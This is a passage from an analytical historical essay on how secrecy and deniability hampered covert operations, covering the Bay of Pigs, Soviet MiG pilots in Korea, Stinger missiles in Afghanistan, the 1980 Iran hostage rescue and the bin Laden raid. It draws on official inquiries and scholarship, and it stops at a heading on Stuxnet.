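At Zapata the exiles would hold a strip of dry ground about 40 miles long, backed by a swamp that troops could cross only by three roads. The swamp would slow Castro's army, but it would also trap the exiles. Kirkpatrick called the area poor guerrilla country and could find no satisfactory explanation for why there was no plan to rescue the force. Members of the Joint Chiefs later said they had assumed that the exiles would take to the hills if the battle went badly. That had been possible at Trinidad, but the planners chose Zapata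 because it had a runway that would make the cover story believable.

### Eight bombers and a cancelled strike

Hawkins wanted all fifteen available bombers to attack Castro's airfields at dawn and dusk on the day before the landing, and again the next day. The State Department resisted, so he and his superiors devised a cover story. An exile would land a B-26 with Cuban markings in Florida and claim that he and fellow defectors from Castro's air force had just bombed their own airfields. Richard Bissell, the CIA official who directed the project, limited the raid to as many aircraft as defectors might plausibly have flown. He first proposed six, then agreed to eight when Hawkins asked for more.

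Hawkins believed that fifteen bombers might have destroyed Castro's air force in a single raid. He also objected to limits on napalm, because an aerial photograph showed 36 tanks in one park and 150 trucks in another. The small raid of 15 April did not hit these vehicles and gave Castro two days to disperse them. Castro also began arresting tens of thousands of suspected opponents. Hawkins's preferred plan would also have given Castro some warning, but only one day.

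The second strike was meant to destroy the aircraft that had survived the first. Late on 16 April, Kennedy cancelled it on the State Department's advice. Hawkins telephoned Bissell and predicted that Castro's aircraft would sink the supply ships, possibly all of them. Bissell and General Charles Cabell, the CIA's deputy director, went to see Secretary of State Dean Rusk, who offered to let them make their case to the president by telephone. They declined, and Rusk concluded that they did not think the strike was vital.

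After the defeat, Kennedy asked General Maxwell Taylor to lead an inquiry. The Cuba Study Group's *Immediate Causes of Failure of the Operation Zapata* (1961), a memorandum from the inquiry, attributed the cancellation of the air strikes partly to a failure to explain the air plan to Kennedy and Rusk, but more to concern about the American position at the United Nations, which was debating Cuban complaints against the United States. The inquiry thought the cancellation was probably the most serious of the restraints on the exiles' air force, because it removed the last good chance to destroy Castro's aircraft on the ground.

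### How much the restrictions explain

Hawkins concluded that operational effectiveness had been "completely subordinated" to hiding the American role. The United States then had to accept public responsibility for a failure, when it might have done so for a success. He argued that no government can keep a paramilitary operation of any appreciable size wholly covert. He therefore thought the United States should be ready to act more openly, and should not start an operation if politics ruled out the military measures it needed.

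He had an obvious interest in blaming the restrictions, since otherwise the fault lay with his own plan. But Taylor's inquiry, the Cuba Study Group, had no plan to defend and largely agreed with him about the landing itself. It found that the exiles lost because they ran out of ammunition. They had wasted some of it, as inexperienced troops often do, but the loss and flight of the supply ships did far more harm. The inquiry attributed this to Castro's remaining aircraft, which it concluded had survived because of restraints that officials imposed mainly to keep the operation covert.

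The inquiry also identified a loss that Hawkins had not included among his main restrictions. The CIA had put no Americans aboard the freighters because of the general order to keep them away from the fighting. Two of the freighters fled south after the air attacks, and the officer responsible for them, who was on another vessel, could not control or find them. The US Navy intercepted them 110 and 218 miles from Cuba. One carried a large supply of ammunition but returned too late to deliver it under cover of darkness.

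In *The Taylor Committee Investigation of the Bay of Pigs* (1984), part of an official history of the CIA, the agency's historian Jack Pfeiffer attacked the inquiry for protecting Kennedy. He pointed out that its four members included the president's brother Robert, who dismissed suggestions that White House changes to the plan had done harm. Military witnesses who made such suggestions risked damaging their careers. Pfeiffer wanted to clear the CIA of blame that he thought belonged elsewhere. His criticism does little to weaken the inquiry's findings on deniability, though, because a panel trying to spare the president had no reason to exaggerate the damage done by his decision to cancel a strike.

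Kirkpatrick disagreed with Hawkins much more fundamentally. After his team had interviewed about 125 CIA employees, he warned against treating the cancelled strike as the main cause of the defeat. He suggested that a better-managed project might never have left the president with such a decision on the eve of the landing. He thought the CIA had organised the project poorly, given it too few of its best people, and failed to ask uninvolved experts to assess the plan or to tell Kennedy that success had become doubtful. Even so, he agreed with Hawkins that choosing the B-26 had severely hampered the operation. His agreement is strong evidence on this point because he was mostly trying to show that the CIA had itself to blame.

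Kirkpatrick also doubted that a successful landing would have achieved much. American intelligence put Castro's army at 32,000 men and his militia at 200,000. The CIA had arms ready for 30,000 Cubans, who were supposed to get past these forces unarmed and wade through the swamp to join the exiles. He found no intelligence that significant numbers could or would have done so.

Hawkins had already argued that nobody had tested the idea of an uprising, because people would not revolt until the invaders looked likely to survive. He noted that about 150 captured militiamen had offered to change sides, and that one agent had reported 2,500 men asking for weapons. The prisoners' offers are weak evidence, since captured men have good reason to please their captors. The agent's report is better, but it concerns only one group, and Castro's mass arrests had made any wider revolt harder to organise.

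Bissell answered Kirkpatrick the following January in *An Analysis of the Cuban Operation*. He wrote that complete deniability is never compatible with the greatest effectiveness, and that a series of decisions in Washington had caused the defeat in the air. He was defending himself as well as the CIA, but he conceded that the landing might have failed even if the exiles had controlled the air. He also doubted whether the 17 Cuban bomber crews could have done everything the plan required.

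The restrictions therefore explain fairly well why the exiles lost control of the air and ran out of ammunition in three days, but it doesn't follow that a less restricted force would have overthrown Castro. With better aircraft and a base in Florida, the exiles might have held the beachhead for weeks and still not seen the uprising they were waiting for.

### What the secrecy gained

The planners kept the time and place of the landing secret. The ships sailed on separate courses to avoid looking like a convoy, and Castro's government apparently did not know they were coming until the exiles began to land. This clandestine success did not depend on old bombers or a camp on a volcano. The planners could have used American aircraft and still kept the date secret.

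Keeping that secret also hampered the operation, because the planners did not tell the Cuban resistance when or where the landing would happen. Kirkpatrick observed that the resistance could hardly have risen in time even if it had been 100,000 strong. Hawkins feared leaks and double agents, which was reasonable after so many arrests. It is harder to see why the CIA also kept its own base in Miami uninformed. About 160 people worked there, many of them in contact with the exiles, and they were unprepared to act when the landing began. Briefing a few of its own officers would have been much less risky for the CIA than briefing agents inside Cuba.

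The attempt to hide US sponsorship failed before the first ship sailed. American newspapers had been reporting the exiles' recruitment and training for more than three months, often with some accuracy, and had linked the CIA to both. Pfeiffer compared the government's deniability by late 1960 to the emperor's new clothes, and Kirkpatrick called it "a pathetic illusion". Officials still kept refusing equipment that might point to the United States, including a surgical tent for the landing beach and modern rifles, although the US military had recently declared several thousand of those rifles surplus. Two days after the exiles' defeat, Kennedy told a press conference that he was the responsible officer of the government.

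A few details stayed hidden for longer. In October 1961 the deaths of the American airmen had still not appeared in print, and the CIA was going to some trouble and expense to conceal the government's role from their families. But the restrictions were mainly meant to keep the United States from being blamed, and they did almost nothing to prevent that.

Kennedy may have wanted only a denial that other governments could pretend to accept, since a state may tolerate a weaker operation to keep a conflict from spreading. That could justify keeping American jets out of the battle, but it is a poor reason to withhold a tent from an invasion that newspapers had already linked to the CIA.

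The planners could instead have admitted that the project was no longer covert and handed it to the Department of Defense, which had the ships, aircraft and trained staff that the CIA lacked. Hawkins and Kirkpatrick both recommended this for future operations of the kind. The landing would probably have been stronger, but it would have done more diplomatic damage and made an uprising no more certain. The planners could also have cancelled. In January Hawkins had advised abandoning the operation if policy did not allow adequate air support. Cancelling later would have been embarrassing, because the exiles would have gone home and talked, but Kirkpatrick judged that the defeat was more embarrassing and also led to deaths.

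## Soviet pilots in Korea and American missiles in Afghanistan: deniability kept and dropped

The restrictions on the Bay of Pigs landing weakened it and failed to hide its sponsor. Such restrictions may still be useful after an opponent has identified the sponsor, if the opponent also prefers to keep quiet. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought the US Air Force for more than two years, and both governments publicly denied it. In Afghanistan in the 1980s, the CIA armed guerrillas against the Soviet army. At first it sent only weapons that nobody could trace to the United States, but in 1986 it began sending one of the newest American missiles.

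### The rules for Soviet pilots in Korea

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and American-led United Nations (UN) forces drove its army back. When China prepared to send troops that October, Joseph Stalin went back on a promise to handle the air war. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* (1991), he feared American bombers and did not want to give Washington a pretext for a nuclear attack. He settled for a limited intervention, and from November Soviet regiments flew the new MiG-15 jet fighter from airfields in Manchuria, across the Yalu River from North Korea. About 70,000 Soviet air-defence troops served along the Yalu during the war.

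The Soviet pilots flew aircraft with North Korean or Chinese markings and wore foreign uniforms. They were supposed to speak only Korean on the radio, which few if any of them understood, so they carried small tablets with common Korean messages spelt out in Cyrillic letters. They were not allowed to fly over the Yellow Sea or territory held by UN forces, because Stalin wanted to be sure that nobody captured a Soviet pilot.

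False markings did not slow a MiG, but the rule against speaking Russian on the radio could get a pilot killed. In a jet dogfight he might have only seconds to warn a colleague, and a list of stock phrases was little use for that. The rule soon broke down, and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force records that American pilots heard Russian during combat. Soviet commanders gradually relaxed the disguise because it was impractical, and later in the war Soviet MiGs often flew with Soviet insignia. Speaking Russian also had a drawback, because a small team of American linguists in Seoul listened to the Soviet frequencies, as one of them recalled in American Heritage. But Korean would have been little safer, since South Koreans could understand it.

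Moscow never lifted the limits on where these regiments could fly. These limits kept the MiGs mostly in the north-west corner of Korea, which American pilots called MiG Alley. There the MiGs could defend the Yalu bridges, the airfields and a hydroelectric station, but they could not support Chinese troops at the front or chase a damaged American aircraft out to sea, where rescue crews were waiting. China had wanted enough control of the air for its bombers to support its spring 1951 offensive. It did not get this, partly because of secrecy and partly because the MiG-15 had a short range and there were few airfields near the border until mid-1951.

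The ban on capture had severe consequences for individual pilots. In May 1951 Lieutenant Yevgeny Stelmakh ejected over UN-held territory after attacking American bombers, and shot himself rather than be taken prisoner. The Korean War Educator, a history website, reports that Soviet airmen strafed another pilot who had come down in the Yellow Sea.

The rules interfered much less with the main job Stalin had given the regiments, which was to stop American B-29 bombers. On 23 October 1951 MiGs shot down three of eight B-29s attacking an airfield at Namsi. Within a week the Americans had flown their last daylight B-29 raid of the war, and they switched to bombing at night.

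The Soviet commander's figures are a poor guide to how well his pilots fought. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Report from the 64th Fighter Aviation Corps of the Soviet Air Forces* (1953), he claimed 1,097 enemy aircraft for the loss of 319 of his own. The US Air Force acknowledged only 139 losses in air combat. He is more useful on why his claimed ratio fell from nearly eight victories per loss up to January 1952 to about two for the whole of 1952. He blamed American fighters that were almost as good as the MiG-15, the difficulty of hitting fighters compared with bombers, and the work of bringing Chinese units into battle. He did not mention the secrecy rules. An officer writing to the people who had imposed those rules might well leave them out, but his other reasons are believable.

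Moscow also withheld its newer fighter, the MiG-17, until the last weeks of the war. The delay may have had nothing to do with deniability, and Air & Space Forces Magazine treats it as a sign of waning Soviet interest in the war.

### Why Washington kept Moscow's secret

By early 1952, American intelligence agencies had concluded that a "de facto air war" was under way between the UN and the Soviet Union, and the CIA estimated that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved. President Truman's government did not make this public. Paul Nitze, who then headed policy planning at the State Department, later explained that disclosure would have led the American public to demand retaliation, and that the government did not want a war with the Soviets.

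In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson draws on such cases to argue that a limited war can escalate in two ways that neither side wants. An angry public may push its leaders to retaliate, or each side may misread how far the other intends to go. Covert intervention reduces both dangers. The public does not see the provocation, but the rival government usually does, and it also sees that the intervener is trying to hide it. Winter-Levy's summary in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (2019) is that the rival learns the intervener cares enough to fight but is restrained enough to avoid an open challenge. If the rival also wants a small war, it stays silent. Carson calls this collusion, though it rarely involves an actual agreement.

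American officials had expected Stalin to reason this way. War on the Rocks' *Covert Wars, To What End?* quotes John Davies of the State Department, who wrote that the Kremlin knew it was "playing with the volatile fire of American democracy".

If Carson is right, Stalin accepted a less effective air force in exchange for a limited war. It is hard to tell whether secrecy kept the war limited, because the rules that hid his pilots also restrained them. Soviet fighters that stayed near the Yalu were unlikely to fall into American hands, but they could not attack UN troops further south. Washington might have tolerated fighters confined to that area even if everyone had known who was flying them. China's intervention is a partial comparison. Its army fought openly, disguised only by the label "volunteers", and the Americans still did not bomb its Manchurian airfields. But the Soviet Union had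 nuclear weapons and China did not yet, so public fighting between Americans and Russians would have been more dangerous.

Carson thinks Stalin had good reason to assume that the Americans would find out about the Soviet pilots. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, however, he probably thought he could keep the secret. If the magazine is right, he was practising ordinary concealment and was lucky that the Americans stayed silent.

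Other scholars questioned Carson's wider theory in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, introduced by Goddard (2020). John Schuessler counted 12 of Carson's 16 interventions as fitting the theory in both outcome and process. But he suspected that great powers fight secretly in wars they can accept losing, so low stakes might explain both the secrecy and the restraint. Dan Reiter pointed out that a covert force has to stay fairly small. China could not have driven the Americans back from its border with a force small enough to hide, so it had to risk escalation. Jessica Weeks noted that leaders partly create the danger of escalation themselves by choosing risky interventions. Carson replied that opponents and third parties also affect that danger, so a leader can't control it alone.

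These objections limit where the theory applies, but Nitze's reason for silence in Korea remains. The historian Kathryn Weathersby, interviewed by American RadioWorks, also says that Truman deliberately kept the secret to avoid a domestic outcry. He could do so by going along with the Soviet disguise.

### Untraceable weapons for Afghanistan

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 to support a communist government against Islamic guerrillas, the mujahideen. The CIA began arming the guerrillas through Pakistan. American officials worried that evidence of American involvement could provoke a Soviet attack on Pakistan, according to War on the Rocks (2019). The CIA therefore bought mostly Soviet- and Chinese-made weapons, which the guerrillas could have captured or bought themselves.

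Against aircraft, the main untraceable weapon was the SA-7, a shoulder-fired Soviet missile. It homed in on heat and worked best from behind, where a helicopter's exhaust was hottest. Soviet crews learned to divert it with flares. Kunkle (2023), in *The Cobra and the Mongoose*, gives it about a 3 per cent chance of bringing down an aircraft. The missile's poor success rate mattered a great deal because the Soviet army relied on helicopters, and had at least 500 in Afghanistan by January 1983.

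The CIA tried some Western weapons before it risked the best American one. The Swiss Oerlikon cannon was too heavy to carry through the mountains. Flares did not divert the British Blowpipe missile because its operator steered it by hand, but he had to stay in the open and watch the target until the missile hit. A Pakistani intelligence source said that the guerrillas had no confirmed kill with the Blowpipe after a year of use.

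The American Stinger missile was much better. It weighed about 35 pounds, homed in on an aircraft from any direction and was hard to fool with the flares the Soviets then used. The US Army did not have it ready for combat until 1981, so deniability did not deprive the guerrillas of Stingers in the first year of the war. After that, deniability hurt them more as Soviet helicopter attacks increased.

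### The decision to send the Stinger

Pakistan's president, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, at first opposed sending the Stinger to Afghanistan because it would reveal American involvement and so Pakistan's. The CIA shared this worry and also feared that the Soviets would learn how the missile worked. Kunkle, drawing on a 1999 article by the political scientist Alan Kuperman, reports that the Soviets already had the design by 1985, because it had leaked from a defence agreement between the United States and three allies. By then, keeping the missile out of Afghanistan could do little to protect the design.

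American aims had also changed, from harassing the Soviets to forcing them out. In March 1985 President Reagan signed a directive that set this new aim and allowed more advanced weapons for the guerrillas.

*U.S. Sends New Arms To Rebels* (Ottaway and Tyler, 1986), a Washington Post report, describes the dispute that followed. Pentagon officials and conservative senators pressed for the Stinger, while State Department officials and some in the CIA resisted. Opponents argued that American-made weapons could turn a local war into a confrontation with Moscow and would make American involvement harder to deny. On 5 March 1986 a group of mostly conservative senators met Secretary of State George Shultz and urged him four times to send the missiles quickly. Each time he asked whether they really wanted him to take that message to the CIA's director, William Casey, and they said yes. Within about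 a week the president had authorised several hundred Stingers for rebels in Afghanistan and Angola.

The Post published all this on 30 March, almost six months before an Afghan guerrilla first fired a Stinger. The administration refused to comment. Although it had given up the chance of an untraceable operation, it still did not acknowledge the operation.

The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that Pakistani officers feared Moscow would see the Stinger as an escalation and that guerrillas who could not read would struggle to operate it. Pakistan refused to let Americans supervise the training in the region, so Pakistani instructors learned to use the missile in the United States and then taught the Afghans, about twenty at a time. This slowed the missile's introduction considerably.

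### Did the Stinger win the war?

On 25 September 1986 guerrillas fired five Stinger missiles and brought down three helicopters. Many Americans came to believe that the missile had defeated the Soviet Union. The Diplomat's *Afghanistan and The Stinger Myth* reports that Charlie Wilson, a congressman who championed the guerrillas, said in 1989 that the missile had made Soviet helicopters useless, and that a CBS programme credited it with winning the war.

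Estimates of the Stinger's accuracy differ widely. Pakistan's Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), which distributed the missiles, counted 187 fired by August 1987 and said that 75 per cent of them, or about 140, hit aircraft. Kunkle also puts the chance of bringing an aircraft down at roughly 20 per cent, which would mean about 37 losses from the same number of missiles. An aircraft can survive a hit, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. ISI wanted the supply to continue and reportedly kept as many as 200 Stingers for itself, so its count deserves some suspicion.

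UN officials estimated in December 1986 that the guerrillas were destroying one Soviet aircraft a day. At that rate they would have destroyed about 300 in ten months. Official Russian figures put Soviet losses for the whole war at 446 aircraft, so the estimate was probably either too high or true only for a short time.

The Stinger also changed how Soviet crews flew, an effect that counts of downed aircraft leave out. Jets began to fly above the missile's range of about 10,000 feet, where their bombing was less accurate, and troops on the ground mockingly called the pilots "cosmonauts". Helicopter crews flew very low and became reluctant to press attacks. But the Soviets quickly fitted their aircraft with better flares, infrared beacons, devices that spread the heat of the exhaust, and sensors that warned of an approaching missile. In 1988 they lost fewer than fifty aircraft. The Stinger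 seems to have done most of its damage between September 1986 and the summer of 1987.

The Stinger cannot have caused Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of seeking a way out of Afghanistan, because he was already following it when the missile arrived. *Afghanistan and the End of the Cold War* says that he came to power in March 1985 and intensified the search for a settlement more than eighteen months before the Stinger's arrival. In November 1986 the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main committee, discussed a withdrawal, and Gorbachev set a deadline of two years. Nobody at that meeting mentioned the Stinger, but guerrillas had been using it for only about two months, and its later effects may have discouraged Moscow from postponing the withdrawal.

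The Afghan guerrillas had perhaps a year of much better air defence after Washington stopped insisting on untraceable weapons. The Soviet invasion of Pakistan that officials had feared did not happen. The early caution may still have been justified, because Gorbachev was looking for a way out of the war in 1986 and had far less reason to widen it than his predecessors had in 1980.

### The missiles that did not come back

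The CIA left the distribution of Stingers entirely to ISI. This kept Americans away from the fighting, but the CIA could not see who had the missiles or whether the holders were using them. Shapiro describes leaders making a similar trade when they give up records for safety. The United States had agreed to supply 1,000 or more Stingers a year. Guerrilla commanders fired fewer than 200 in about the first ten months, and hoarded others as status symbols or for the civil war they expected after the Soviets left.

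Soviet special forces captured four Stingers from guerrillas early in 1987. Another group of guerrillas strayed into Iran with sixteen, which border guards seized, and Iran displayed several Stingers at a military parade that September. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Terror Use of Afghan Rebel Missiles Feared* (1988) that by March 1988 senior American officials were worried that terrorists would get the missiles.

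In the 1990s the CIA set aside $65 million to buy Stingers back, for up to $100,000 each. The programme had little success, and 300 to 600 missiles were still missing late in the decade. When American troops prepared to enter Afghanistan in 2001, intelligence officials believed the ruling Taliban had about 100 of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Troops Could Face Missiles U.S. Sent Afghanistan in ‘80s*.

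The untraceable SA-7s could also go missing, but they were much less dangerous to aircraft. The Stinger problem arose because an excellent weapon was sent through a supply system designed for deniable weapons. Once newspapers had reported the shipments, American officers could have counted the missiles in Pakistan without revealing much to Moscow, though Pakistan might well have refused to let them.

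### If everyone knows, is concealment wasted?

Cormac and Aldrich describe the American operation in Afghanistan as implausibly deniable, meaning that it was unacknowledged but obvious. Reagan hinted openly that the United States was helping the guerrillas, and senators toured the Pakistani side of the border. In their view, governments gain a useful ambiguity from such operations.

Britain even found it useful to let others think its covert action was more aggressive than it was. In 1980 the foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, refused to deny that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was sending arms to Afghanistan. He thought a denial would give Moscow less reason to seek a political solution and would expose the government to criticism at home. Britain could not have created this exaggerated impression with a tightly hidden operation.

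By that reasoning, the SA-7s and the lists of Korean phrases may have been wasted effort. Cormac and Aldrich also warn that a target may miss an ambiguous message, as happened in the 1960s when British raids failed to deter Indonesia because its army communicated badly. They add that rumours can spread beyond the sponsor's control and make conflict more likely.

Carson provides the best answer to the charge of wasted effort. He says that press coverage "reduces (but does not eliminate)" a covert operation's ability to prevent escalation. The opponent's government can ignore an intervention only while its own public lacks undeniable proof, and the sponsor has to work to keep such proof out of sight. Truman could keep quiet about intelligence reports and Russian voices on the radio, but he would have found it much harder to do so about a Soviet pilot in an American prison camp, especially if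 reporters had found out. The sponsor also cannot know beforehand whether its opponent will keep quiet, so it has to plan for one that might not.

Cormac and Aldrich partly agree, since they say that open acknowledgement can invite retaliation. They differ from Carson mostly over how much concealment is needed to preserve ambiguity. Carson's answer justifies measures that keep conclusive evidence from the public, such as the ban on flying where the enemy could capture a pilot. It does much less to justify making pilots use Korean phrases, which hampered them in combat. Both governments stayed silent even after Moscow stopped insisting on the phrases, so their silence had not depended on them.

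## The Iran hostage rescue, 1980: secrecy inside the force

The Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and the Soviet pilots in Korea worked under restrictions meant to hide who had sent them. In April 1980 the United States tried to rescue more than 50 Americans whom Iranian militants were holding in Tehran. It did not intend to deny the attempt afterwards, so American aircraft and troops could take part openly once the attack began. Until then the mission had to stay secret, because the captors could kill or move the hostages if they learned that soldiers were coming. To preserve surprise, commanders kept even their own planners, pilots and weather forecasters from learning much about one another's work.

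### From the Nimitz to Desert One

The plan for Operation Eagle Claw needed two nights, as Radvanyi (2002) describes in *Operation Eagle Claw*. On the first night, eight RH-53D helicopters would fly from the aircraft carrier Nimitz to Desert One, a landing site about 600 miles away, where six C-130 transport planes would meet them with fuel and 132 soldiers and support staff. The helicopters would then carry the rescue party to a hideout near Tehran. On the second night, the soldiers would drive to the embassy, free the hostages and fly out with them.

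On 24 April one crew abandoned its helicopter in the desert after a warning that a rotor blade might be failing. The others flew into two clouds of dust, and a second helicopter turned back when its instruments failed. The remaining six reached Desert One between 50 and 85 minutes late, but one had a broken hydraulic pump, which left five working helicopters. Commanders had decided beforehand that they needed six, so they called off the mission. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit a C-130 and eight men died.

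### Nobody outside to check the plan

The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked six senior officers under a retired admiral, James Holloway, to review the attempt. None of the six had taken part in it or known about it beforehand. The resulting *Rescue Mission Report* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1980) covers 23 issues and usually gives the planners' reasons, an alternative and the alternative's drawbacks. The planners' reason was very often operations security, the measures taken to keep an adversary from learning of a planned operation.

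The planners considered asking a few experienced outsiders to criticise the plan as it developed, but decided against it to limit the number of people who knew. They reviewed their own work instead. The Joint Chiefs also did without the staff officers who normally examine plans for them. They were briefed together three times, and as far as Holloway's group knew, nobody issued a final written plan before the mission. William Odom was an Army general on the staff of Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. In *Memorandum From William Odom of the National Security Council Staff*, he told Brzezinski that he had sat in on one briefing and wondered how the Chiefs could judge whether the plan was feasible.

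An outside critic might have questioned the number of helicopters. The planners raised it from four to six, seven and finally eight as the rescue party grew. They used 18 months of fleet records to check that eight was an acceptable risk, but they also wanted to send as few as they could to protect secrecy. Holloway's group thought that planners not constrained by secrecy would have asked for at least ten, and for as many as 12 if they had relied on peacetime records. The Nimitz had room for a few more, and Desert One had enough fuel for ten if commanders accepted a smaller reserve.

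Suppose each helicopter had an 85 per cent chance of reaching Desert One in working order. If their failures were unrelated, at least six of the eight would get there in working order about 89 per cent of the time. With ten helicopters, the figure would be about 99 per cent. The real benefit of two extra helicopters would have been smaller, because the dust affected all of them.

The declassified Top Secret version of the Joint Chiefs of Staff report adds that the planners and the Chiefs underestimated the likelihood of mechanical failure. They were therefore weighing the risk of a leak against too low an estimate of that danger. *Hostage-rescue mission's weak link*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that when reporters asked, Holloway said he would "feel pretty dumb" calling eight helicopters adequate. But he said this after three of the eight had failed, and his group acknowledged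 that the planners' statistics could have seemed persuasive at the time.

### Forecasters, pilots and radio silence

The task force's weather team worked in the intelligence section and had no direct contact with the crews who would fly the mission. An intelligence officer carried its forecasts to them on regular visits. Commanders had adopted this arrangement for security. The team knew about suspended dust in Iran and had a table showing how often it occurred in each place and month, but the helicopter pilots said nobody had told them about it. The forecasters also heard no questions from the pilots that might have shown them what mattered in flight.

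Better contact would not have produced a correct forecast for 24 April, because the weather team did not predict widespread poor visibility that night. Holloway's group also conceded that a meeting might not have covered dust. But pilots who knew of the danger could have prepared for it, and planners might have looked harder for ways to reduce it.

Radio silence did more direct harm. The helicopter leader landed to escape the dust and reported this by special radio to the task force commander, who ordered him to continue, but the other crews could not hear the conversation. The pilot who turned back was about 25 minutes from the edge of the dust and 55 minutes from Desert One, where the sky was clear. The crew of the leading C-130 knew this, but the information did not reach him. He later said he would probably have continued if he had known.

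With his helicopter, the force would have had the six it needed. According to Holloway's group, the Nimitz could have sent him the information by secure radio with little risk of exposing the mission. The rescue might still have failed, because the helicopters were so late that the next flight might not have finished before daylight.

Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the loss of the first helicopter. Inspectors had found no cracks in 210 rotor blades from this model, and crews had seen the same warning in training. Radvanyi writes that nobody told the Marine pilots, who were used to an older warning system, that they did not have to land immediately on this model. The planners had hurriedly put together a mixed group of Navy and Marine crews around a minesweeping squadron. Holloway's group thought a complete Marine assault squadron, with its own training staff, might have investigated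 the warning. It would also have made a more believable cover story.

### Rehearsal and command

The force practised every part of the plan but never the whole plan together. Commanders thought regularly assembling everyone would endanger secrecy, and the plan also kept changing. After some joint exercises, the C-130 crews flew home and sent in their comments instead of discussing problems with the helicopter crews in person. A trial of Desert One on 13 and 14 April used only two C-130s and four helicopters.

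On the night of the mission, the noise of 28 engines made it hard to talk or use a radio. People were hard to make out in the dust, and some helicopter pilots did not recognise the authority of the men giving them orders. The commander at the site had no clearly marked command post and no messengers.

Command had been unclear for months. A Marine colonel believed he was in charge of the helicopters, although nobody had formally appointed him. A general who was officially a consultant on Iran directed much of the helicopter training. The Joint Chiefs already had a plan for responding to terrorism, with procedures for organising a force and protecting its secrets. The planners set it aside, partly for secrecy, and built a new organisation while they trained for the mission.

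A full rehearsal would probably have exposed these problems. It could not have prevented the helicopter failures, and Holloway's group judged that clearer command at Desert One would not have changed the outcome. But a rehearsal might have made the departure safer. The eight men died during the withdrawal from Desert One, which Radvanyi notes the force had never rehearsed.

### Secrecy or rivalry between the services?

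Holloway's group classed 11 of its 23 issues as major, and security was one of them. Odom found it hard to disagree with the list. He wrote that security restrictions had made most of the other ten problems worse, but that the group was "too hard on some aspects of security". He put more of the blame on rivalry between the services.

The Navy had not named a commander for its part of the force. Odom said it usually avoided doing so to keep from being drawn into joint organisations. He also criticised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General David Jones, for improvised appointments that left authority over the aircraft unclear. In his view, rivalry had already stopped the services from forming an effective joint task force in 1977, two years before the hostage crisis.

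The C-130s could have guided the helicopters through the dust, and Odom called the failure to use them this way inexcusable. C-130s had guided helicopters in the 1970 raid on Son Tay, a prison camp in North Vietnam. General Leroy Manor, who commanded that raid, was a member of Holloway's group. The planners of the Iran mission told the group that they had not considered guides because they expected clear weather, and because the two aircraft flew at very different speeds. The omission was mainly a misjudgement about weather, but the Top Secret version of the Joint Chiefs of Staff report says that looser rules on shared routes and radio channels would have let the C-130s guide the helicopters.

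Odom had reasons to stress rivalry, since he wanted a stronger central military staff and a new command for the Middle East, and he told Brzezinski that the report could be used to support major changes. But he accepted some of the blame himself, admitting that he had encouraged Brzezinski to have confidence in the operation. His explanation is compatible with Holloway's. The services' reluctance to work together left gaps in command, and secrecy made those gaps harder to notice because few people could see the whole organisation.

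### How much more commanders could have shared

Holloway's group concluded that commanders could have taken most of the omitted measures without harming secrecy if they had had a more precise security plan. It still wanted a strict need-to-know rule, but one based on "selective disclosure rather than minimum disclosure". Commanders would choose whom to tell by what each person could contribute, whereas the task force had mostly tried to keep the number small.

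The case for sharing more within the force is strongest for measures that Iranians had no chance of seeing. A weather officer could have visited the pilots at their guarded training site, and a few carefully chosen officers could have reviewed the plan. Some people on the edge of the operation had already guessed its purpose and kept quiet. Intelligence officers who regularly worked on it had figured out roughly what it was, so keeping its purpose from them did little for secrecy, and some said they would have been more useful if they had been told at the start.

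A full rehearsal and extra helicopters would have made the mission easier to detect, but Holloway's group thought both were worth the risk. Its proposal to send a C-130 ahead to check the weather was riskier, because people in Iran might have seen the plane and then watched for others. The planners had rejected such a flight for that reason, and their decision is easier to defend than the separation of pilots from forecasters.

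The group's conclusion that most of these measures would not have harmed secrecy is a little too strong, because elsewhere in the Joint Chiefs of Staff report it accepted that looser rules would have made discovery somewhat more likely and that nobody could say when the secret would have got out. The strict rules did keep the secret until the aircraft had left Iran. A safer conclusion is that commanders accepted large operational risks to avoid some very small risks of a leak, much as officials did after 2001 when they hid a surveillance programme from many of the government's lawyers.

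Much of the loss thus came from how commanders designed the secrecy, but they could not easily have fixed the design in a few weeks. The group's alternative relied on a standing organisation with trusted staff and secure communications. In November 1979 the United States had no force ready for a rescue, and the planners thought they might have to attempt one at any moment.

### McRaven's theory and the bin Laden raid

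The blog Navy Reads (2018) lists both security and repetition, meaning repeated rehearsal, among the principles of McRaven's theory of special operations. Both help attackers reach "relative superiority", the point at which the smaller force gains a decisive advantage, by limiting friction, the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the accidents and delays that upset plans in war. Security includes hiding the timing of an attack, which a force can do while rehearsing repeatedly at a guarded base.

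By McRaven's principles, Eagle Claw was strong on security but weak on repetition, and its two-night plan was far from simple. His eight cases, which date from 1940 to 1976, are too few to show how much each principle contributes. The research organisation CNA (2020) notes that critics have also challenged the theory.

McRaven himself combined secrecy with extensive rehearsal in the 2011 raid on bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad. *The Abbottabad raid and the theory of special operations* (Wirtz, 2021) traces how his ideas influenced the raid. Two days after the raid, *Bin Laden dead* (Steiden, 2011) reported that the Navy SEALs who carried it out had practised on a one-acre model of the compound in a sealed-off part of Bagram air base in Afghanistan. The planners also used "red team" exercises to look for serious flaws, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *SEAL Team Six*.

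The military news site SOFREP says the SEALs also trained in Nevada, at an altitude close to the target's, before anyone told them who or where the target was. The planners withheld this most sensitive information but shared what the team needed to practise the assault and test the helicopters. The United States did not tell Pakistan about the raid until it was over.

One helicopter crashed in the compound, but the force had others in reserve and flew everyone out after killing bin Laden. The raid was in many ways easier than the Iran mission. The SEALs had a much shorter flight and a single compound to attack, and they came from a standing command the United States had created after the failure at Desert One. Even so, rehearsal took weeks, and the 9/11 Memorial & Museum's *The President Considers* records that officials grew worried about a leak as time passed.

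## Stuxnet: the cost of hiding a cyberattack

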